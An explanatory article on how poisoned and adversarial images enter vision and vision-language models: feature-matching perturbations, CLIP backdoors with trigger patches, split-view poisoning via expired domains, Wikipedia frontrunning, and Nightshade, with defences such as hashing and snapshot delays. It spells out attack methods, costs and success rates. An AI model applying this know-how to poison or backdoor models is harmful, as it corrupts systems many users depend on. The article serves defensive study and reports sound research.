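# How poisoned and adversarial images reach vision models, and how to keep them out

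## What poisoned and adversarial images are, and where they can enter

Adversarial and poisoned images are images that someone has made or altered to cause a vision model to malfunction. An adversarial image causes an error when a trained model processes it. A poisoned image is added to a model's training data and makes the model misbehave later, often on images that nobody has tampered with. The models at risk include classifiers, which sort images into categories; text-to-image generators, which create images from descriptions; and vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text.

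Both problems are older than today's models. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures of computer worms. It dates the discovery of an effective method for making adversarial examples against neural networks to 2013. Most research since then assumes that the attacker's image is already in place. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examine how an attacker would get it there.

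### The adversarial example

A digital colour image is a long list of numbers. Each pixel has three, for red, green and blue, and each number runs from 0 to 255. If x stands for the whole list, an adversarial example is

x_adv = x + δ, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The perturbation, δ, is a list of the same length, holding the amount added to each number. The double bars with the ∞ symbol mean the largest entry in that list, ignoring plus and minus signs. So the perturbation budget, ε, limits how much each number can change. Any number of them can change, and usually nearly all do.

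Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, set ε, the limit on how far each colour value may change, at 16/255, a usual choice for attacks on VLMs. It is written as a fraction because software rescales colour values from 0–255 to 0–1. Each value can move up or down by 16 steps, about 6% of the range. A purple pixel with the values (120, 80, 200) may become any colour between (104, 64, 184) and (136, 96, 216). A channel already at 250 can rise only to 255. An image 224 pixels square, the size used in that study, has 150,528 values to adjust. The limit only roughly matches what people notice. A change of 16 steps tends to disappear in fur or foliage but may show as faint texture on a clear sky.

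The attacker still has to choose δ, and many attacks on VLMs do so by feature matching. Most models that process images begin with an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers called its features, or its embedding. Pictures with similar content get similar features. Suppose the attacker starts from a photograph of a cat and picks a photograph of a marble statue as the target. The task is then to

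choose δ to minimise 1 − cos( f(x + δ), f(x_target) ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where f is the encoder and cos is cosine similarity. To compute it, one multiplies the two feature lists entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of both lists. The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they stand at right angles.

A computer finds δ over many rounds. In each round, it works out whether raising or lowering each number in the image would bring the features closer to the statue's, moves each number one small step in that direction, and trims any change that exceeds ε. Jia and colleagues run 300 rounds. A person still recognises a cat in the resulting image, but the encoder passes on features close to those of a statue. In most current VLMs, the language model gets its information about the picture from the encoder, so an error there can carry through to the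 answer.

This calculation requires the encoder's weights, the numbers that the network learned in training. An attack is white-box if the attacker has access to the target model's weights, and black-box otherwise. (NIST uses "white-box" more broadly, for full knowledge of the system, including its training data.) Companies that sell access to a closed model keep its weights private, so an attacker has two options. In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the image on surrogate models, open models whose weights anyone can download, and sends it unchanged to the closed model. Jia and colleagues add up the feature distance over several surrogate encoders, because a perturbation fitted to only one may exploit quirks that the target does not share. In a query attack, the attacker sends the target many versions of the image and uses its answers to improve the next version.

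### How a model learns to match images with captions

Many of these attacks, and many of the filters against them, rely on a training method called CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI's Radford, Kim and colleagues describe in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP trains an image encoder and a caption encoder together. Both produce feature lists of the same length, so a picture can be compared directly with a sentence.

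Training proceeds in batches. Take a batch of four pictures (a cat, a bicycle, a statue, a bowl of soup), each with its caption. Four pictures and four captions make 16 possible pairings, of which four are real. The computer calculates the cosine similarity of all 16 and then adjusts both encoders so that the four real pairings score higher and the other 12 lower. Radford and colleagues use batches of 32,768 pairs, which gives more than a billion pairings per batch. Written out for image i in a batch of N, with s_ij for the similarity between image i and caption j, the quantity to reduce is

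loss_i = −log [ exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ) ]

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption out of the N in the batch. The model also learns τ, which sets how strongly small differences in similarity affect this probability. Training repeats the calculation in the other direction, from each caption to the N images, and averages the two results.

The finished model can classify a picture by comparing it with sentences such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and picking the best match. It can also filter a dataset by scoring each picture against its own caption, so that poor matches can be thrown out. Builders of VLMs often attach just its image encoder to a language model, which is why attackers so often choose CLIP encoders as surrogates.

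The loss does not depend on whether a caption is true. Training treats a picture and a text as a match because they arrived together. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, point out that these pairs pass from the internet to the learning algorithm without human review. If enough photographs of statues arrive with captions about cats, the model will learn to associate statues with the word "cat", just as it would if the captions were accurate.

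### Poisoned samples and backdoors

The attacker adds a small set P of poisoned samples to the clean training set X, and the victim trains on the combined set, X ∪ P, with an unaltered algorithm. The attacker needs no access to the training process.

In a simple case of poisoning, an attacker publishes photographs of marble statues with captions such as "a cat asleep on a sofa". A text-to-image generator trained on enough of these pairs will draw a statue when a user asks for a cat. The basic attack in *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) works the same way, pairing pictures of cats with captions about dogs. Because the attack targets an everyday word, it affects any user who types that word.

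Other attackers use targeted poisoning to make the model misread only one particular picture, for instance to take one photograph of a statue for a cat. Carlini and Terzis pair that picture with many different captions about the false category, because with only one caption, training could match the false pair by changing the caption's features instead of the picture's. When many captions share the picture, it is easier to change the picture's features, which is what the attacker wants.

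A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns from poisoned samples and shows only when a chosen trigger is present. To plant one, the attacker takes many different pictures, puts the same mark on each (Carlini and Terzis use a small checkerboard patch) and captions them all as, for example, cats. The trained model handles ordinary pictures normally, but tends to classify any picture with the mark as a cat. The attacker therefore has to reach the system twice, once during training to plant the association and once afterwards to show the trigger.

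The mislabelled statues are dirty-label poison, because people can see that the captions don't match the pictures. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) says this mismatch makes such attacks hard to carry out in practice, since a filter can look for it. Clean-label poison avoids the mismatch. The attacker can take real photographs of cats, keep their true captions and add a perturbation δ that moves their features towards a statue's. People still see a cat captioned "cat", but the model learns to associate the word with statue-like features. Backdoors can also be clean-label. *CleanCLIP* (2023) tests one that puts a trigger patch on pictures whose true captions already contain the word "banana", so that the patch and the word repeatedly appear together.

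The literature uses "clean-label" in two senses. For NIST, it means that the attacker does not control the label. *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025), which deals with poisoned databases that a model searches for material, uses it to mean that the picture and text match for a human reader. The two definitions give different results when an attacker can replace a picture but not its caption. If the attacker puts a picture of a statue above a caption about a cat, the attack is clean-label for NIST, but a reader would see the mismatch. The second definition is more useful to someone guarding a dataset, because it shows whether comparing pictures with captions could expose the poison.

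### From a web page to a finished model

A photograph of a cat on a hobbyist's website can end up in LAION-5B, a public dataset of 5.85 billion image-caption pairs (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI never released CLIP's training data, and the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) still describes the LAION family as the most common basis for open versions of CLIP.

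The path begins with the page's code, which gives the picture's address and usually an alt-text, a short description that is shown if the picture does not load and that screen readers read aloud to blind people. LAION uses this text as the caption. Whoever runs the site chooses the picture and writes the alt-text, so an outsider with their own website controls both the image and its caption at this stage. Most visitors would never notice a false alt-text, as Shan and colleagues observe, because browsers normally hide it.

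Common Crawl, a public web archive, then copies the page. It publishes a snapshot of the web about once a month, and recent ones hold around 3 billion pages each. The site's owner can leave the page open to crawlers but cannot make them visit it.

LAION's software extracted image addresses and alt-texts from these snapshots and downloaded the pictures. It dropped pairs with fewer than 5 characters of text or less than 5 KB of image data, along with redundant and potentially malicious files. It then used CLIP to remove English pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.28 and pairs in other languages below 0.26. This step removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidates. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) describes much the same sequence for DataComp, another large public dataset. The cat image passes these filters easily if its alt-text mentions a cat. The filters exist to improve quality, and Carlini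 and Terzis warn that such cleaning was never meant as a security mechanism.

LAION then published a list. Each entry has the picture's address, its caption, its dimensions, its similarity score and automatic scores for watermarks and sexual content, but not the picture itself. Anyone training on the dataset has to download the pictures again, perhaps years later. In the meantime, whoever controls the address, who may be a stranger who bought an expired domain, can serve a different picture. The caption and similarity score on the list still describe the original picture. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning. It requires a public list, because the attacker has to know which addresses a trainer will visit. LAION has since issued a revised dataset, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs. According to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption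 19M)* (2025), the revision followed the discovery of links to suspected child sexual abuse material in the original dataset.

Some datasets, such as Wikipedia's regular snapshots, distribute copies of the content instead of addresses. An attacker who can predict when a page will be copied can edit it just beforehand, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning poisoning. The edit stays in the snapshot even if moderators undo it minutes later.

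On the LAION path, the trainer now has a local set of pictures and may filter it again. The trainer may also discard the alt-texts and have a captioner, a VLM that describes images, write new captions. This removes any false words the attacker wrote but makes the captioner a new point of entry. *CaptionFool* (2026) explains that a perturbation in the picture can make a captioning model produce a false description, and *The Alignment Illusion* points to proposals for poisoning the captioner itself.

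Models are usually trained in several rounds, and each round brings in new images. Shan and colleagues note that developers trained several versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion by continuing from earlier ones, and that other companies continue training public models on their own data. Later rounds often use much smaller datasets, such as fine-tuning sets for a particular task or preference data, in which people record which of two outputs they like better.

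After release, the model's weights may stay fixed, but it keeps receiving new inputs, which can include adversarial examples. A user can upload one directly, or the system can fetch one from a database it searches or a web page that an AI agent opens for a user.

### The routes compared

A route is the path by which an attacker's image gets into a model's training data or its inputs.

| Route | Image | Caption or text | Timing | Is inclusion certain? | Is the effect lasting? | Who is affected |
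|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the picture behind a listed address | Yes | No | Any time before the download | Yes for downloads while the attacker holds the address, if nobody checks the file against the original; filters may still drop it | Yes, in every model trained on that download | Users of those models |
| Edit a page just before a scheduled snapshot | Yes, where the snapshot includes images | Yes | Must fall in a short window | Likely if the attacker predicts the time correctly | Yes, the snapshot keeps the edit | Users of models trained on the snapshot |
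| Publish images for crawlers to collect | Yes | Yes, until someone rewrites the captions | No control over the crawl | No | Yes, once a model has learned from enough samples | Users of models trained on the collection |
| Poison captions, fine-tuning data or preference data | Often | Sometimes, directly or through the captioner | Depends on when the trainer accepts data | Depends on access to the source | Yes, until retraining removes it | Users of that model and of models built on it |
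| Upload an image to a deployed model | Yes | Yes, the accompanying message | Full control | Yes, unless an input check stops it | No, though the attacker can send it again | Mainly the service, and people who rely on that answer |
| Place an image where a deployed model will find it | Yes | Often, the surrounding text | No control over when the model fetches it | No | As long as the image stays up | Every user whose system fetches it |

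An attack's reach through a route is how many models, users or inputs it can affect, and for how long. The last two columns show the upper limit of that reach, and the column on inclusion shows how likely the attack is to have any. An uploaded image is almost certain to reach the model but may corrupt only one answer. If that answer decides whether a marketplace publishes a listing, everyone who later sees the listing is affected too. A photograph on an obscure website may never enter a dataset, but if enough similar photographs do, they can change a model for all its users, and deleting the photographs will not undo the change.

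## Changing web images before a dataset is downloaded or copied

Most large public image datasets, including LAION-5B, are lists of web addresses and captions, without the pictures. One reason is size. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the pictures LAION-5B links to take up several hundred terabytes. The other reasons are privacy and copyright, since sharing only links avoids distributing copies of other people's photographs. Incidents1M, a collection of disaster photographs, also consists of labels and addresses, which *Theia* (2026) attributes to copyright and bandwidth. The practice has spread to video. LAION's *Open by default* describes a dataset built on 1.3 billion video addresses.

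In split-view poisoning, an attacker might take over a hobbyist's expired domain and put a picture of a statue at an address the dataset lists as a cat. While they hold the domain, they control what every later download from it receives. An attacker could also gain control of an address by breaking into the website, pressuring its owner or altering unencrypted traffic on its way to the trainer. A site's owner can swap the pictures without buying anything. Carlini and colleagues counted only expired domains, so their figures understate the exposure.

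### How much of a dataset is for sale

The holder of a domain name must keep paying a registrar, a company that sells domain names. If the payments stop, anyone can take over the name. Carlini and colleagues used two data centres to look up every domain in ten datasets, once in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found that it did not exist, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale that August. They excluded names held by squatters, who register lapsed names to resell them, because buying from a squatter is often slow and expensive.

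They then ranked the buyable domains by the number of listed images per dollar and worked down the ranking until an imaginary budget of $1,000 ran out. These are the results for six of the ten datasets:

| Dataset | Release | Images listed | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub (faces) | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
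| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en (the English part of LAION-5B) | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% |

Older datasets tend to have more expired domains because owners have had longer to let them lapse, although COYO-700M breaks the pattern.

The ranking puts the cheapest images first, so the cost per image rises as the attacker spends more. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could buy control of at least 0.01% of any of the ten datasets for less than $60 a year. Carlini and colleagues note that existing attacks on uncurated data often need only about 0.01% of it. For LAION-400M, which has 408 million images, that is about 40,000 images at roughly 0.15 cents each. With $1,000, the attacker gets at least 200,000 images at about half a cent each.

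Those 40,000 images have the captions that the domains' former owners wrote. An attacker who wants to corrupt what a model learns about the word "cat" has to find lapsed domains that hosted images with captions about cats, which may leave far fewer than 40,000 usable images.

A dataset can be vulnerable on the day it is released. COYO-700M came out on 30 August 2022, while Carlini and colleagues were writing their paper. They checked it that day and found that 0.1% of its images, about 750,000, were on expired domains that an attacker could buy for less than $1,000 in total. Collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year, and some of the earliest websites in it had expired before its release.

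### How many people still download the pictures

Buying a domain doesn't change copies that trainers already have, so the attack would reach nobody if everyone reused an old download. To check whether people were still downloading the images, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset, the three that had hosted the most listed images and three chosen at random. Their server logged every request and answered those for images with "not found", so nobody received a poisoned picture. It ran for twelve months from August 2022 and received about 15 million requests a month.

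Much of this traffic came from search engines and other web crawlers. To identify dataset downloads, the researchers applied two tests to each IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Within some period, the address had to request at least 90% of the dataset's images on the six domains, including at least one from each. At least half of its requests to those domains also had to be for images in the dataset. A general crawler is likely to fail at least one test, because it isn't designed to visit six unrelated websites and fetch exactly the dataset's files.

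For Conceptual Captions 3M, 2,401 IP addresses requested images in a month. The first test alone left 70 of them, the second alone left 2,007, and the two together left 64. The order of the requests supports the method, because most downloaders requested the images in the order of the published list. That order is random, so a program without the list is unlikely to have followed it. About 77% of the traffic also carried the browser label that img2dataset, the most popular tool for downloading such datasets, sends by default.

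The log showed at least ten full downloads a month of LAION-400M and at least seven of LAION-2B-en. Across all the datasets, Carlini and colleagues count more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. (They give the period for this total as six months, although the logging lasted twelve.)

The true number is probably higher, because the tests miss people who spread a download over several IP addresses. They also miss people who download only a subset, such as LAION-Aesthetics, whose pictures come almost entirely from LAION-2B-en. A subset uses the same image URLs as the full dataset, so images served from a purchased domain can reach its users too. However, the log does not record how many downloaders trained a model, or how many other people used those models.

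### What a thousand swapped pictures do

Earlier attacks on models like CLIP, including the targeted poisoning that Carlini and Terzis describe, assumed that the attacker writes the captions. An attacker who buys domains can only choose among existing captions, by choosing which domains to buy. To make a model classify an unrelated picture as an apple, Carlini and colleagues found 1,000 images with captions that mentioned apples, all on domains that could be bought, and replaced each image with the unrelated picture. They made the swaps only in their own copy of LAION-400M. They did this for ten categories, and the domains for all ten would have cost no more than $1,000.

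A second set of attacks targeted the safety filter of Stable Diffusion 1.4, which blocks a picture if its CLIP features are too close to those of certain phrases about sexual or otherwise unsafe content. For each of ten harmless pictures, the researchers replaced 1,000 images that LAION's metadata marked as unsafe with that picture. If the attack works, the filter blocks the harmless picture, so an attacker could keep a company's logo or a politician's portrait out of a service.

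They then trained one CLIP model with all 20 attacks in place. It assigned six of the ten pictures in the first set to the false category. In the second set, the filter flagged about nine of the ten harmless pictures (the study gives 90% in one place and "above 90%" in another). Each attack used 0.00025% of the dataset, or one image in about 400,000, which is a fortieth of the share that $60 buys.

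The test shows that the attack can work without any control over captions, but the success rates are rough. Six successes in ten tries is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 80%, and a second training run might give a different count. The attack was also crude, putting 1,000 copies of the same picture under captions that didn't fit it. A trainer who removed duplicates after the download, or recalculated how well each picture matches its caption, would have a good chance of noticing. Filters that the publisher ran before releasing the list can't catch the swapped images, because the swap happens later.

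### The search for real attacks

Such domains had been available for anyone to buy for years, so Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had bought them. They searched for domains that had changed hands since the dataset's release and now served different images.

The original files were available for Conceptual Captions 3M. Among domains hosting more than ten of its images, one matched the description. It belonged to a squatter whose server returned an advertisement for every image request. The squatter probably had no interest in datasets, but anyone who then downloaded Conceptual Captions 3M got an advertisement paired with each caption for that domain's images. A stricter comparison, which counted any change to a file, found two more domains. Both registrations had lapsed without a change of owner, and the images were the same but re-encoded.

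Nobody had saved LAION-400M's original pictures, only their CLIP features. The researchers compared these with the features of their own downloads from April and August 2022 and counted a picture as changed if the cosine similarity fell below 0.99. By August, 183 million pictures had changed, on 4.2 million of the dataset's 5.6 million domains. The researchers examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious.

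This makes a large, clumsy attack before August 2022 unlikely, but a small one could have escaped notice. An attacker who needs 1,000 images might use only a handful of domains, which a sample of a few thousand out of 4.2 million would probably miss.

### Checking that the picture is still the same

A trainer can stop split-view poisoning by comparing each file with a record of the original. The publisher puts every picture through a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a string of 256 bits, and adds the result to the list. The trainer repeats the calculation after downloading and keeps a picture only if

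SHA-256(downloaded file) = hash on the list

Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. *Trainwreck* (2023), which presents an attack on training images already in a defender's storage, recommends the same comparison against a clean copy.

At the time of the survey, only PubFig and FaceScrub, two of the oldest datasets, came with hashes for checking downloaded images, and hardly anyone used them. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each and found one per dataset that could check the hashes. After they contacted the publishers of all ten datasets, six datasets gained SHA-256 hashes, including LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also wrote an option for img2dataset to check the hashes.

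The conference reviewers who accepted the study objected that its attack works only where a standard precaution is missing, and so exposes no new flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked the precaution, as did three more released since the paper first appeared. The reply is convincing on the practical question, because datasets without the precaution are still vulnerable even though the remedy is known.

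There is also a reason to leave it out. Websites change their files for harmless reasons: they convert pictures to a smaller format, crop them or upload a sharper version. People see the same cat, but the bytes differ, so the hash does too. Carlini and colleagues measured the loss on Conceptual Captions 3M by comparing files from 2018 with a fresh download in 2023:

- The original dataset had 3.3 million pictures.
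- 2.9 million addresses still served a picture.
- 1.1 million of those pictures matched their original hash.

Enforcing the hashes reduces the share of the dataset a trainer keeps from 88% to a third. The publishers of LAION-400M made their hashes optional because, as Carlini and colleagues put it, many people would rather have an accurate model than a secure one.

A perceptual hash avoids most of this loss. It summarises the general look of a picture, such as its pattern of light and dark, so a resized copy gets the same hash or a very similar one. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes. They are good at distinguishing a re-encoded photo of a cat from an advertisement that has replaced it, but an attacker can alter a poisoned picture step by step until its hash matches the listed one. This resembles feature matching, with the hash in place of the encoder's features. Clean-label poison is the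 easiest to get past the check because the new picture already looks almost exactly like the old one. Comparing CLIP features has the same weakness.

A trainer who can't discard two thirds of a dataset could treat every mismatched file as a new picture from an unknown source and filter it from scratch. This gives up the guarantee for those files, but it avoids relying on a similarity score computed for a different picture.

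A matching hash shows only that the file is the same as the one the publisher hashed. LAION (2024) reports that it computed hashes for LAION-5B in early 2023, in response to the work of Carlini and colleagues, but the dataset draws on web snapshots up to September 2022. If somebody swapped an image between the snapshot and the hashing, the published hash matches the swapped version. Publishers can avoid this by hashing each image when they first collect it.

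LAION's account also mentions MD5, an older hash function, where Carlini and colleagues list SHA-256. Researchers can produce two different files with the same MD5 hash. This would help an attacker who had supplied the original picture and planned the swap in advance, but it doesn't let an attacker replace a stranger's photograph with a file that has the same hash. SHA-256 prevents both kinds of swap.

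### What has changed since 2023

Re-LAION-5B, which LAION released in August 2024, is still a list of links. Its hashes provide the guarantee LAION claims, that no previously unknown picture can enter a training set, only if users compare them with the hashes of the pictures they download. The current img2dataset calculates a SHA-256 hash of every picture by default but compares it with a published one only if the user asks. Without that comparison, the trainer has a record of what arrived but can't tell whether the publisher saw the same thing. Older lists also remain in use, and LAION's *Questions, answered* notes that past releases circulate through torrents, which LAION cannot control.

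Newer counts of dead links suggest that the number of abandoned addresses keeps growing. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) puts the share of dead links in LAION-5B at about 10%. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) covers the smallest version of CommonPool, the collection behind DataComp. All of its images were available in March 2023. In April 2025, 21.4% of the links (about 2.7 million) failed, including 1.5 million that pointed to websites that no longer existed.

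That is roughly 12% of the collection, far more than the 0.71% that Carlini and colleagues found on expired domains in LAION-400M. But the two figures measure different things, because a website can disappear while its owner keeps paying for the domain, and an expired domain may already belong to a squatter. Neither of the newer studies counted domains for sale, so the prices from 2022 and 2023 may no longer hold.

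Researchers also still download images from old lists of links. *Theia* describes a fresh download of 100,000 pictures from Incidents1M. When a link failed permanently, the software took the next link from the remaining 1.7 million. It also excluded incomplete files and error pages. These checks protect against broken downloads, but a complete, valid photograph of something else would pass them.

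Publishers can avoid this problem by distributing the images themselves, if they have the right to. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) presents a dataset of 12 million public-domain images distributed this way, partly because other people can change what a web link serves. Cooper (2024), in *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*, argues similarly for openly licensed images, noting that LAION's decaying links make poisoning possible and prevent anyone from rebuilding the dataset exactly. Such collections are much smaller than LAION-5B, and the stored copies keep any poison the images already contained when they were copied.

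Other tools help after a dataset has been downloaded. The security company Trail of Bits released one, described in *Datasig* (2025), that calculates a compact fingerprint of a whole dataset. An organisation can later use these fingerprints to compare the data behind two models without keeping the data itself. If somebody discovers that a download contained poison, this could help establish which models learned from similar data, though it doesn't keep the poison out.

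### Editing a page just before a snapshot

Wikipedia forbids automated crawling of its live site, so people who train models rely on its regular snapshots, which are the main target for frontrunning poisoning. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time will rarely be captured in a snapshot. The attacker therefore has to predict when the page will be copied.

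When Carlini and colleagues studied Wikipedia's snapshots in 2022, it was easy to predict when each article would be copied. Snapshots of the English edition started on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several programs shared the work, and each copied its articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so an article copied five hours into one snapshot would be copied about five hours into the next. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict the time to within about 30 minutes. Their estimates of past copying times were uncertain by up to 27 minutes on average, so they assumed that an attacker could predict the time to within an hour.

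They also needed to know how long bad edits survive. Making some would have harmed Wikipedia, so they searched 18 months of existing edits for the comments that editors leave when they undo a change. About 32% of these corrections came more than an hour after the edit before them. Carlini and colleagues then estimated the share of malicious edits that a snapshot would capture:

A(a) = (1/N) Σ_i [1 − R_i(a)] · [1 − L_i(a)]

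N is the number of articles, and a is how far the attacker shifts each edit from the predicted copying time. R_i is the probability that editors undo the change to article i before the program copies it. L_i is 1 if the edit comes too late to be copied and 0 otherwise. An earlier edit is more likely to be undone before the article is copied, and a later edit is more likely to miss the copying. At the best value of a, the result is 6.5%.

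The 6.5% figure is better read as the chance that one well-timed edit to an average article ends up in the snapshot. Nobody could rewrite 6.5% of Wikipedia, because limits on editing speed and bans would stop them long before. The estimate is conservative in that it counts an edit as late whenever it might have been late, and allows only one try per article, while a real attacker could repeat the edit on a few chosen pages. However, the researchers picked the best a with hindsight, which slightly favours the attacker.

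Of the 35 other language editions examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The estimated share of an edition that could be poisoned ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, so the timing of the copying is more predictable.

These measurements all concern the text of articles, which includes captions and the names of picture files but not the files themselves, which are stored separately. An edit captured in a snapshot can therefore put a false caption under a picture or point the article to a different file. If a dataset builder uses the snapshot only to find pictures and downloads the files later, replacing a file works only if the replacement is still there when the builder downloads it. The 6.5% is a reasonable guide to how often an attacker could mismatch pictures and captions, but not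 to how often one could get an altered picture into a dataset.

Wikipedia's share of the training data limits the effect further. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential language model from 2018, but *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that it makes up only 0.067% of the documents in a modern text collection. If edits to 6.5% of those documents were captured, about 0.004% of the collection would be affected. The danger is greater for models trained mostly on Wikipedia, as many models for smaller languages are.

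### Random order and delay

The attack depends on a short gap between the edit and the copy, so defenders can lengthen the gap or make it unpredictable. Carlini and colleagues proposed two ways to do this.

Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order, so that an attacker would have to keep a bad edit in place for the whole snapshot to be sure of success. If the snapshot takes 24 hours and editors take 2.5 hours on average to notice vandalism, a bad edit would be live for about 2.5/24 of the snapshot, and roughly 90% of targeted articles would be copied without it. This estimate assumes that the attacker doesn't use several accounts to restore the edit after each correction.

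Alternatively, Wikipedia could take a snapshot of its articles, delay releasing it, and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. The researchers estimate that extending the time for corrections from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%. Accepting corrections from anyone would let an attacker use the delay to delete good material.

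Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the study appeared. Dataset builders who work from snapshots can get some of the same benefit without waiting for Wikipedia to act. They can compare a snapshot with a later one and set aside any picture or caption that editors have since reverted.

Both remedies rely on somebody recognising the bad edit. A false caption may stand for weeks in a rarely visited article or an edition with few moderators. A small adversarial perturbation is even harder to catch, since an editor who compares the picture with the original may see no reason to undo the change.

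## Publishing images for web crawlers to collect

Anyone with a website can put images online and wait for a crawler to collect them. The attacker needs no list of addresses and can also write the captions. But most of the images may never reach a training set. If each image has a probability p of getting through collection and filtering, an attacker who needs n poisoned samples in the training data has to publish about n/p images. For example, if crawlers collect one image in ten and half of those pass the filters, p is 0.05, and the attacker has to publish about 2,000 images to get 100 into the training data. The result also depends on luck, because a crawler that skips a site collects none of its images.

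The attacker has limited influence over p, so the danger depends largely on n. In experiments, n has ranged from three images to about 2,000, depending on what the attacker wants the model to do and how much clean data it learns from.

### Poisoning CLIP with a handful of images

Earlier clean-label backdoor attacks on classifiers required poisoning about 1% of the training data. Carlini and Terzis estimated that an attacker would have to alter a million images to poison OpenAI's CLIP training set at that rate, which they considered unrealistic. They then trained their own CLIP models on Conceptual Captions 3M and found that far fewer poisoned images were enough.

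In their targeted attack, they paired one picture with captions about a false category, chosen at random from the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection. With three such pairs among three million, the models assigned the picture to the false category 40% of the time. That rate comes from 32 trained models, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 60%.

The backdoor needed more samples than the targeted attack because the model had to learn that the checkerboard patch outweighs everything else in any picture, rather than just memorise one picture. With 300 pictures carrying the patch, the backdoor worked about half the time. Adding the patch, which covers less than 1% of the image, to two unrelated pictures raised the average cosine similarity of their features in the poisoned model from about 0.1 to 0.78. The poisoned models were about as accurate as clean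 ones on ordinary pictures, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the attack.

Carlini and Terzis put their samples directly into the training set, so their figures give n, the number of samples in that set. An attacker who relied on crawlers would have to publish more than n samples.

### Concept sparsity

To spoil what a text-to-image generator draws for an everyday word such as "dog", an attacker has to outweigh the many correct pictures of dogs and similar animals already in the training data, but not the whole dataset. Even in a large dataset, only a small fraction of the images relates to any one concept, a property Shan and colleagues call concept sparsity.

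Shan and colleagues measured how often concepts appear in LAION-Aesthetics, which has 600 million image-caption pairs. They treated every noun in the captions as a concept. A concept's word frequency is the share of captions that contain the noun. Its semantic frequency also counts captions with related words, such as "puppy" for "dog". They identified related words by comparing the words' features in CLIP's caption encoder. More than 92% of the nouns had a word frequency below 0.04%, and more than 92% had a semantic frequency below 0.2%.

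These small shares still amount to many images. Shan and colleagues write in their introduction that a concept typically has training images "on the order of thousands", but 0.04% of 600 million is 240,000. Even "alien", one of the rarer words they list, appears in the captions of about 52,000 images. Their estimate of thousands does fit the small dataset they used to train a model from scratch, where a concept had 2,260 related images on average. This difference in scale affects how far their results apply to commercial models.

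### How Nightshade makes its images

Poisoning a concept by plain mislabelling, such as putting captions about dogs on pictures of cats, took between 500 and 1,000 samples in their experiments. That is a lot if most published images never reach the training set, and a filter that compares pictures with captions can spot the mismatch. Nightshade is their attempt to solve both problems.

Shan and colleagues first tried the perturbations of Glaze, an older tool that disguises an artist's style. The attack needed about 800 samples, hardly an improvement. They attributed the high number to inconsistency. Ordinary pictures of dogs show different breeds, poses and backgrounds, and some of their captions mention a dog only in passing. Each picture pushes the model's weights in a slightly different direction, and the pushes partly cancel out. Poisoned images that all push the same way can therefore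 outweigh a much larger set of ordinary ones.

To make the model draw cats when a user asks for a dog, Nightshade builds such a set in three steps:

1. It selects captions that are closely about dogs, using a text encoder to compare each caption with the word.
2. It has an existing text-to-image model draw "a photo of a cat" many times. These anchor images show cats as such models typically picture them, without the variety of real photographs.
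3. It takes the real photograph that belongs to each caption and adds a perturbation that moves its features towards those of an anchor image.

The third step is the same feature matching that attackers use for adversarial examples, here with the image encoder of a text-to-image model. Only the perturbation budget works differently, because Nightshade sets it with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look to people. The budget therefore limits the overall visible change instead of the change to each colour value.

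To people, the poisoned image still looks like a dog and matches its caption about a dog. Having a captioner rewrite the text hardly weakens the attack, because the captioner usually describes a dog too. Making one image took 94 seconds on average on a single graphics card, so a hundred would take less than three hours.

### Tests on new and updated models

Shan and colleagues tested both attacks on four text-to-image models. They trained one from scratch on a million image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions, which took eight days on one high-end graphics processor. The other three, Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, were existing models that they trained further on the poison plus 100,000 pairs from LAION-5B (50,000 according to their appendix). They then asked each poisoned model for pictures of the targeted concept and used a CLIP classifier to check whether the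 pictures showed something else.

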